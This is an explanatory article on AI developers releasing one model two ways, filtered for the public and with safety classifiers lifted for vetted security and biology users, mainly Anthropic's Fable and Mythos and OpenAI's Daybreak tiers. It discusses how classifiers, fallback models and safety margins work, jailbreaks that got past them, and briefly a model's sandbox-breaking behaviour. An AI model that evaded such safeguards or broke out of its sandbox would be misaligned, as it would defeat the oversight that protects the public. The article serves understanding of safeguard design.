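# Releasing one AI model two ways: behind safety filters for the public, with filters lifted for vetted users

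## How one model can be released in two forms

Some AI developers now offer one model in two tiers at the same time. Anyone can use the public tier, which has all of the developer's safeguards against misuse. The developer lifts some of those safeguards in the vetted tier, which is only for people and organizations it has checked. The main example is from the American company Anthropic, which has offered Claude Fable to the public and Claude Mythos to vetted users since June 2026. Most of the published figures on how such pairs work come from the developers.

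### One request, two kinds of user

Suppose someone pastes the source code of a file server into a chat window and asks for any flaw that would let an outsider run commands on the machine. The engineer who maintains the server would ask this to fix the flaw, but a criminal could use the same words to find a way in. Specialists call such work dual use because it serves both attackers and defenders or scientists. Anthropic gives code scanning as an example. It writes that only context separates legitimate from harmful uses of the riskier kinds of security work, namely who is doing the work and under what authorization. A filter that reads only the text cannot verify either fact, since a criminal can also claim to be authorized. Checking the person beforehand supplies some of that context, which is the basic case for a second tier.

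Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes. The prohibited class covers ransomware, other malware and the sabotage of power or water systems, which help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it) and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Professionals do both every day. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly reachable systems, and the benign class covers patching, log analysis and analyzing captured malware. The public and vetted releases differ mainly in how they treat the high-risk class, which Anthropic counts as harmful only in the public release, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

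Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other available tools, so it shrinks as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. Every scanner now detects it, so a model that finds it today gives them no uplift.

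For Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss. That rule is difficult to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. In September 2026, the company based its rule for Fable 5.1 on a distinction that is easier to observe. Everyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, but the filters block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. Anthropic reasons that people who search binaries are more often attackers without access to the source code. It concedes that some have innocent reasons, and the rule stops them too.

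### The model and the system around it

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Customers use a larger system, in which the weights run on servers behind account checks, filters and logs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that they have the same weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the latest pair, from November 2026, as one underlying model. The two versions in each pair should therefore perform about equally well on any task that triggers no filter.

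Releasing a model in two forms depends on the developer keeping the weights private. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach and set out its theory. Under structured access, a developer offers controlled, arm's-length use of an AI system instead of handing over the software. Shevlane distinguishes controls on use (who may use the system, and for what) from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop people from removing the controls on use. Both are necessary because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer tried to prevent.

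Publishing only part of the software does not solve the problem, as Shevlane shows with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft worried about offensive output, so it published the model without the last piece of code, which produces text. The model was unusable unless people found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A developer that hosts the model can instead give different users different permissions and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

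*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. A developer also decides whether to give access to the public or only to selected people. Fable and Mythos are at the same level, since customers reach both through servers and cannot download either. They differ in who can use them and in their safety filters.

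### What a request passes through

Users need an account before they can ask about the file server. On the public tier, this may be little more than a login. For the vetted tier, developers run trusted access programs, which are procedures for checking and admitting applicants. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes one that also sets conditions on the account itself. From June 2026, individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on extra login security, or their organization must attest that its own sign-on resists phishing. This matters because anyone who stole an account would gain its permissions.

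The next safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic uses two stages for Fable 5.1. First, a probe screens all traffic, using the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges it had collected and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It emphasized long tasks with many steps because it thinks widespread abuse would come through them.

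If the classifiers let a request through, the model may still decline it, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. That training is part of the model's weights. A developer can quickly switch off a classifier for one customer, but generally has to retrain the model to remove a trained refusal. Classifiers also check the model's answer, since an innocent-looking question can produce a harmful reply. Those in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) cover both requests and outputs.

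Anthropic passes a blocked request to a less capable model and tells the user, a method called fallback. Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 still uses Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests but uses the newer Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's default GPT‑5.5 does not substitute another model's answer. It may flag the chat and suggest that the user rephrase or apply to the vetted program, or it may decline and offer something safer, such as a script that checks for vulnerable software versions.

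Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently across all its tests of cyber capability. Because of the resulting fallback, Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that the public model gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, but this holds only for requests that the classifiers catch. When a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past safeguards, succeeds, the full model answers.

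The last layer applies after a conversation ends. Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this class, including Mythos, to be kept for 30 days. Its reason is that some attacks are spread across many requests, and a filter that checks each request separately may miss them. The company says it will not train models on these records and that it logs every time a person looks at them. Anthropic calls the combination of layers defense in depth and does not claim that any single layer would be enough.

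### The safety margin

No classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the simplest design, the classifier gives each request a score *s* for how dangerous it looks, the developer picks a threshold *t*, and the system blocks every request with *s* ≥ *t*. A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a miss is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering *t* reduces misses but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite. As long as some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

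In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a high threshold, it catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones, so it lets 100 harmful requests through and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and blocks 5 percent of the harmless ones, so it lets only 10 harmful requests through but blocks 49,950 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks 444 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught. The ratio is so high because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small error rate among them blocks many requests.

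Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It said it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected users to find the result frustrating. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The margin also makes some jailbreaks less effective, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the filter falls among requests that were probably harmless anyway.

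Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5 percent of sessions, on average, triggered the safeguards. A biologist can learn little from an average over all users, because Fable 5 sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model.

The number of blocks can also fall without the filter becoming looser. A developer can reduce blocks by raising the threshold, but also by shortening the list of things it wants to block or by training a classifier that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic shortened the list by allowing searches for flaws in source code, but kept the margin wide. For Fable 5.2, the company reports about 55 percent fewer blocks than for 5.1 in early testing, including about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Help Net Security noted that the company also says the safeguards are as robust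 as before. If both claims hold, a higher threshold alone is unlikely to explain the change. The number of blocks can't settle this, because it doesn't include the harmful requests that the filter missed.

### Degrees of "unfiltered"

"Unfiltered" can mean several things, most of which leave many safeguards in place. One is switching off the classifiers for a single field. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted for its cybersecurity partners. It planned a separate program for biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the same cyber safeguards the public has.

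Another way is to keep the classifiers running but have them block less for verified accounts. OpenAI illustrates this with a prompt asking for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT‑5.5 refuses by default, but for a member of the trusted access program it writes the exploit and adds a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. For members, the safeguards still block password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

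OpenAI also has a variant called GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which it says it trained mainly to refuse less and does not expect to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5. In OpenAI's follow-up example, the user asks to run the exploit against a live address. GPT‑5.5 with trusted access declines and offers a safer check, whereas GPT‑5.5‑Cyber breaks into the test server and returns details of its operating system. Because GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was trained differently, it is a related but separate model rather than the same weights behind different filters.

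A "helpful-only" model has no safeguards, not even trained refusals. Such versions exist during development, and Anthropic uses them for testing. In one trial, a helpful-only model has 400 attempts to persuade the safeguarded model to do offensive cyber work. Outside evaluators may also receive versions without refusal training. Anthropic does not list helpful-only models among the versions it offers vetted customers.

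Having the weights is the fullest form of access. Anyone who has them can remove any safeguard, and the developer can neither monitor how the model is used nor recall it. Restricting downloads to selected people helps only somewhat, because recipients can pass the files on. Solaiman cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its makers first offered it in hosted form.

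Vetted customers normally get a version in which the classifiers are off or more lenient in their own field, and OpenAI gives a smaller group the more permissive variant. The model's trained refusals mostly remain. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, and the test results fit the first description better. Usage rules and monitoring also remain. OpenAI pairs its most permissive access with stricter identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse. A security engineer who asks Mythos for the flaw in the file server gets the full model's answer, but the exchange stays on record for 30 days.

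## How Anthropic split Claude Fable from Claude Mythos

Anthropic released the vetted tier first. In April 2026, it gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Axios later wrote that Anthropic had considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. When it started Glasswing, Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to all its users if it could build safeguards that reliably prevented misuse.

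The vetted group grew before any public version existed. Axios described the first members as a handful of organizations. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries, according to announcements on its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### The launch of June 9

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners on June 9, 2026, less than three months after ruling out a public release. Both are "Mythos-class" models, Anthropic's term for this level of capability. Anthropic told partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The model itself was therefore no safer, and the case for a public release depended on the new filters.

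Anthropic says that in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also accepted filters that were too broad, because its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, and it planned to narrow them afterwards. Many of the changes to Fable between June and November narrowed the filters.

The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers so that it picks up Claude's abilities. Anthropic had found large-scale attempts to do this for competing models in authoritarian countries, and it worries that someone could release such a copy without safeguards. A single distillation request may be harmless, since the danger comes from collecting many answers. In June, the older Opus 4.8 answered any request the filters caught.

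Both tiers cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Vetted customers paid nothing extra to have safeguards lifted. Anthropic expected very high demand and planned to include Fable in its subscription plans only until June 22, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits.

### The suspension of June 12

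The plan lasted three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

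Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anyone with an account could use the public tier. Anthropic knew from vetting which organizations were using Mythos, but an American company in Glasswing may well employ foreign engineers, and Anthropic would have had to check each of them.

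The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later wrote that the government had acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. By that account, the weakness was in the public filters, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber filters lifted. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in describing the problem as small.

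Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly every new release. This argument assumes, as Anthropic said openly, that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts, and it said the directive did not follow such a process.

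Vetted users got access back first. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1 after a 19-day absence. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

Fable came back with an additional classifier, which Anthropic had trained to catch the jailbreak technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to company figures reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It also made Fable block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

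Anthropic also committed to giving designated government agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to the agencies, and will set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, as Anthropic had spent about ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind an executive order on advanced AI. The order came out on June 2, ten days before the suspension.

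### Four classes of cyber use

When Fable returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber filters should and should not stop, expanding on the four classes of request described earlier. The table gives one example of each class and shows how Anthropic intended to treat it on Fable 5 in July 2026.

| Class | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic | Block every request |
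| High-risk dual use | Trying to get past a company's login page for a reward it offers to people who find flaws | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Testing the protocol that encrypts web traffic, for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Translating an old program into a more secure programming language | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

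Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, to test whether their own systems would detect them. It prohibits these techniques anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. The prohibition appears to apply to vetted users too, since Anthropic treats only the high-risk class differently in the two tiers.

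A second tier matters most for the high-risk class. This class includes moving from one compromised machine to another, escaping from a virtual machine (a simulated computer meant to contain whatever runs inside it) and checking the security of factory controls, telephone networks or payment systems. Security staff do all of this in authorized tests. Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) describes the block on this class as temporary, lasting until Anthropic has stronger controls for limiting access to trusted users.

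The classes describe what Anthropic wants its filters to do, but the filters only approximate this. Secure coding is on the benign list, yet SC Media noted that in launch week the security veteran Matt Suiche found that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic says the classifiers may change as it learns how they behave in practice.

The cyber filters cover attacks on computer systems but leave out much of what people would call online crime, such as scams that involve no malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets and cheating in games. Separate classifiers handle some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Anthropic also does not count tricking Claude into revealing its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) as a cyber risk, because the company publishes those instructions.

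### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Searches for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could use, were the hardest to classify. In July, Anthropic still counted a search as low-risk if other models or tools could also find the flaw, and as high-risk if they would miss it.

Security specialists have long held that finding and responsibly publishing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government agrees in most cases. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published description, or work out from a security patch what it repairs. Anthropic therefore blocked the automatic writing of exploits. It also tried to block the discovery of very complex flaws that normally only top experts can find, in case a jailbreak gave criminals access to them.

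Version 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, dropped that distinction for source code. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5 already let anyone search source code for flaws. The engineer who pastes in a file server's code now gets the full model's search without applying to any program. If she then asks for a working exploit to prove the flaw is real, the filters should trigger and Opus 4.8 should answer instead.

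In July, Anthropic wrote that if many widely available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable find and fix it too. That may be one reason for the change, since blocking source code searches in Fable protected less once Opus 5 could do them for anyone. It can't be the only reason. Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reports, so the model that Mythos and Fable share can probably find some flaws that Opus 5 misses. The September rule lets the public use Fable to find those flaws in source code, which the July rule would have prevented. Anthropic in effect accepted that it would help attackers somewhat in order to give every defender a stronger search.

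Anthropic widened the safety margin elsewhere to compensate, because the new model was more capable. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its filters triggered more readily than Opus 5's.

The filters also affect some work that isn't about security. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests how well a model completes programming tasks on its own. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on it and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, although they are the same model. Cybersecurity360's *Claude Fable 5.1 e Mythos 5.1* reports Anthropic's explanation that the gap mainly reflects tasks where Fable's cyber safeguards intervened.

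### How the biology filters narrowed

Anthropic's older models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company was no longer sure that this was enough, so it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the fallback model. Anthropic said it did this because it was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems.

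One of its tests illustrates the second reason. Gene therapies often use a harmless virus to carry the treatment into cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished results from Dyno Therapeutics, which develops these carrier viruses. Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The result was promising for medicine, but Anthropic also took it as a warning, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test covered only the simplest trait of a simple virus, so it is weak evidence about harder design problems.

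By version 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

Anthropic had already narrowed the filters in August, when it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, evidently in their August form. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* gives the same figure, but as the drop in false positives on harmless medical questions compared with the original filters.

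Judging by that wording, someone asking about a diagnosis or a drug was more likely to get the full model's answer after August, while a laboratory scientist may have noticed little difference. Even in version 5.2, Fable blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security.

Scientists whose requests are blocked now get better substitute answers than they did in June, because Anthropic had made Opus 5 the fallback for biology by the time it released 5.2. But a stronger fallback also gives better answers to users the filter was right to block. In cybersecurity, where the fallback is still Opus 4.8, a stronger one would also weaken Anthropic's claim that Fable offers attackers no more than Opus 4.8 does.

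### What Mythos users can and cannot do

Anthropic said in June that it lifts Mythos's filters field by field, depending on why it admitted the user. A security engineer who asks about altering a virus faces the same biology filters as the public. A pharmaceutical researcher could ask about viral proteins but couldn't have the model test her employer's network for weaknesses.

Anthropic used two names for the biologists' version in its launch post, describing it in one place as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed and in another as Mythos 5. Either name fits, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their permissions.

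Splitting permissions by field limits the damage from a mistake in vetting. If Anthropic admits the wrong biologist, or someone steals a biologist's account, the cyber filters still apply. But a team that works in both fields, such as one that secures laboratory equipment, would need both sets of permissions.

Anthropic also changed how people get access. Under Glasswing, it added partners periodically in consultation with the US government, though it said from the start that it wanted to let organizations apply. They can now apply through two programs, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Anthropic developed the life sciences program in coordination with the government, according to Free Press Journal.

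The life sciences and cyber programs did not open Mythos at the same pace. When version 5.1 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos remained limited to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences. According to the Anthropic system card published the same day, the life sciences program offered relaxed biology safeguards, but the cyber program would offer the equivalent only "in the near future". Anthropic later expanded the cyber program, and security teams can now apply through it for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

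They can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public under the same names. Anthropic says the program will cover future models too. Vetted access is therefore now a status that a customer can use across several models, and is no longer tied to the name Mythos. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now says that the company may let customers apply for "adjusted safeguards" in certain dual-use or high-risk fields, and that running into a block is not in itself a sign that a user has broken the rules.

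Companies that have not gone through the cyber program can still benefit from Mythos through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan their code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches for a person to review. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, but it doesn't give them direct access to the model. In Shevlane's terms, this is a control on use. It restricts what the model can be used for, while the verification programs restrict who can use it. Penetration testers still have to apply for direct access because their job is to break into running systems.

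### Version 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks after 5.1, and they were still its newest pair in mid-November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the division between the tiers stayed the same. The price of both tiers fell to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's rule of keeping all traffic for 30 days now has exceptions. Under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records stay on the customer's infrastructure, and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them there. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe are among the companies trying it in a private test. Until the system is generally available, eligible members of the cyber program who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic may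 hold no records for some of the users with the fewest cyber filters.

One new restriction applies to both tiers. During training, Anthropic limited how much the model improved at certain kinds of research that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models or making them run faster on specialized chips. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related skills, such as programming, did not get worse. Because the limit is in the shared weights, Anthropic can't lift it for a vetted customer by switching off a classifier.

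## Other developers that have split access to a model

OpenAI began vetting security users in February 2026, two months before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners. Some of OpenAI's vetted users get the public model with looser filters, much as Mythos users do. Others get a separate model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less and, in later versions, to be better at security work. Restricted releases are older than both programs. In two cases, from 2019 and 2023, the developer gave selected people the model's weights and could not take them back.

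### The first trusted access program

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it was preparing a vetting program. Its models had improved quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI warned that some coming models might reach "High" on its Preparedness Framework, the scale it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could help with complex intrusions or develop exploits for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

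OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals went through an automated identity check. Organizations that wanted more permissive models could seek a limited partnership, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Most approved members kept using the existing models, but with safeguards that interrupted dual-use work less often.

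### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-5.5-Cyber

In April, OpenAI added a different model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it made by fine-tuning GPT-5.4 (training the finished model further, which changes its weights). Some security partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions, and the new one refused less. OpenAI also gave it new abilities, such as analyzing compiled binaries, which Fable's filters now restrict for the public.

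Only members of the program's highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, and OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. US government agencies could not use it at launch, though OpenAI was discussing access with them. OpenAI also warned that it might restrict the model for customers who want OpenAI to keep no records, especially those who use the model through another company's platform, where OpenAI has less information about who is making requests and why.

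OpenAI planned to expand the whole program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with the roughly 40 organizations that had Mythos Preview at the time. The figures are not quite comparable, because most participants in OpenAI's program would get ordinary models with looser filters. The group that first received GPT-5.4-Cyber was much smaller.

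In May, OpenAI offered both kinds of access with GPT-5.5. Verified defenders could use the model with fewer blocks from the classifiers for finding and ranking flaws, analyzing malware and checking that patches work. OpenAI recommended this option for most security teams. It still blocked stealth (hiding an intrusion), persistence (keeping a foothold after a break-in), and the theft and attacks on other people's systems mentioned earlier. OpenAI gave the separately trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, for work such as penetration testing.

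On June 22, OpenAI replaced the May version of GPT-5.5-Cyber with one that was more capable as well as more permissive, according to its *Daybreak* (2026). On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, the new version scored 39.5 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95 percent. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, the new version scored 85.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. Refusals may explain part of these gaps, since a model that declines a task fails it regardless of its ability.

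By late June, OpenAI had also expanded trusted access through partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. It let security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products they sell. As with Claude Security, these companies' customers could benefit from the model without direct access to it.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

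In August, OpenAI reorganized vetted access into two tiers of Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue gave approved users OpenAI's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red added models trained for security work. The newest was GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training.

OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one exploit. The results appear in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

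| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed the result, because the model's training still led it to refuse almost every request in the test. Only further training removed these refusals. The test provides little evidence about the ordinary defensive work that Blue is for. To measure how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, OpenAI chose the kinds of request that the general model is likely to decline.

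In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for a program that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided a method, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without the filters. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, even though it was a Red model. Such a program would be useful to a thief too, because cookies can keep a person logged in to a website. OpenAI said in May that vetted users would still not be able to get help with credential theft. Either it had relaxed that limit for Red customers by August, or it now considers such a program acceptable when the user has permission to test the machine.

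OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6-Cyber are mixed. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits on ExploitGym and at finding serious unknown flaws. It did worse on a test that also graded the written report, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best on a harder exploit test under the standard limit of 300 turns. These results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat all other OpenAI models on every task.

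OpenAI says approval for Blue or Red access depends on factors such as who the applicant is, the intended use and the risk. The company may ask about an organization's security capabilities and the work it wants to do, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to individuals as well as organizations. By the end of November, according to OpenAI, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red access as an exception. Independent penetration testers not backed by an approved organization therefore generally cannot get the models made for their work.

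After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding application, it stays off until the user turns it on. Approved customers are not allowed to offer this access to their own customers. Security companies that want to do so must join a separate partner program. In August, OpenAI extended that program to Red models on the condition that only the partner has direct access (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

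### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Critical is the level above High on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released Astra to the public in September with standard safeguards, and made access with fewer refusals harder to get than it was for earlier models.

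At the end of November, OpenAI still gave Blue users reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models of the same generation as Astra. On Astra, Blue users got reduced refusals only inside the workspace of an organization that also had Red approval. OpenAI removed that exception for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where reduced refusals require Red access. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for those models on November 17. Turning on Red loosens Astra's safeguards without switching to another model, which makes Astra with Red the closest OpenAI counterpart to Mythos.

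GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on November 5, is a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI rates it Critical too. OpenAI first released it to selected Red customers, who need separate approval to use it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber is open to every organization with Red access. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026), access requires identity verification, single sign-on and multifactor authentication. By default, requests through the programming interface must also come from approved network addresses, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to use the model.

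These customers still face limits. OpenAI checks whether the model's actions match what the user has authorized, and it blocks some requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure and essential services, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Deciding which requests to block is hard because operators and saboteurs would want to know about the same flaws. In a trial with the industrial security company Dragos, for example, a model with Red access to a mock power plant found two zero-days in software that manages the equipment protecting the grid. OpenAI says it refined its safeguards after the trial.

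OpenAI reports that its new model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These scores are not comparable with the 39.5 percent that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June, because OpenAI had since rebuilt its version of the test. OpenAI also reports that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 in the same setup, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

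Outside sources only partly confirm OpenAI's claim that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. A Mozilla engineer praised the model in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) and confirmed that it had found unknown high-severity flaws. EconoTimes checked Mozilla's October security advisory, which credits OpenAI staff for some of the flaws but does not give the total of 81.

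### Why a retrained model is a weaker comparison

Fable and Mythos share weights, so any large gap between their scores is probably due to the safeguards. The same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Blue. A gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra could come from the model or its restrictions, because OpenAI changed both.

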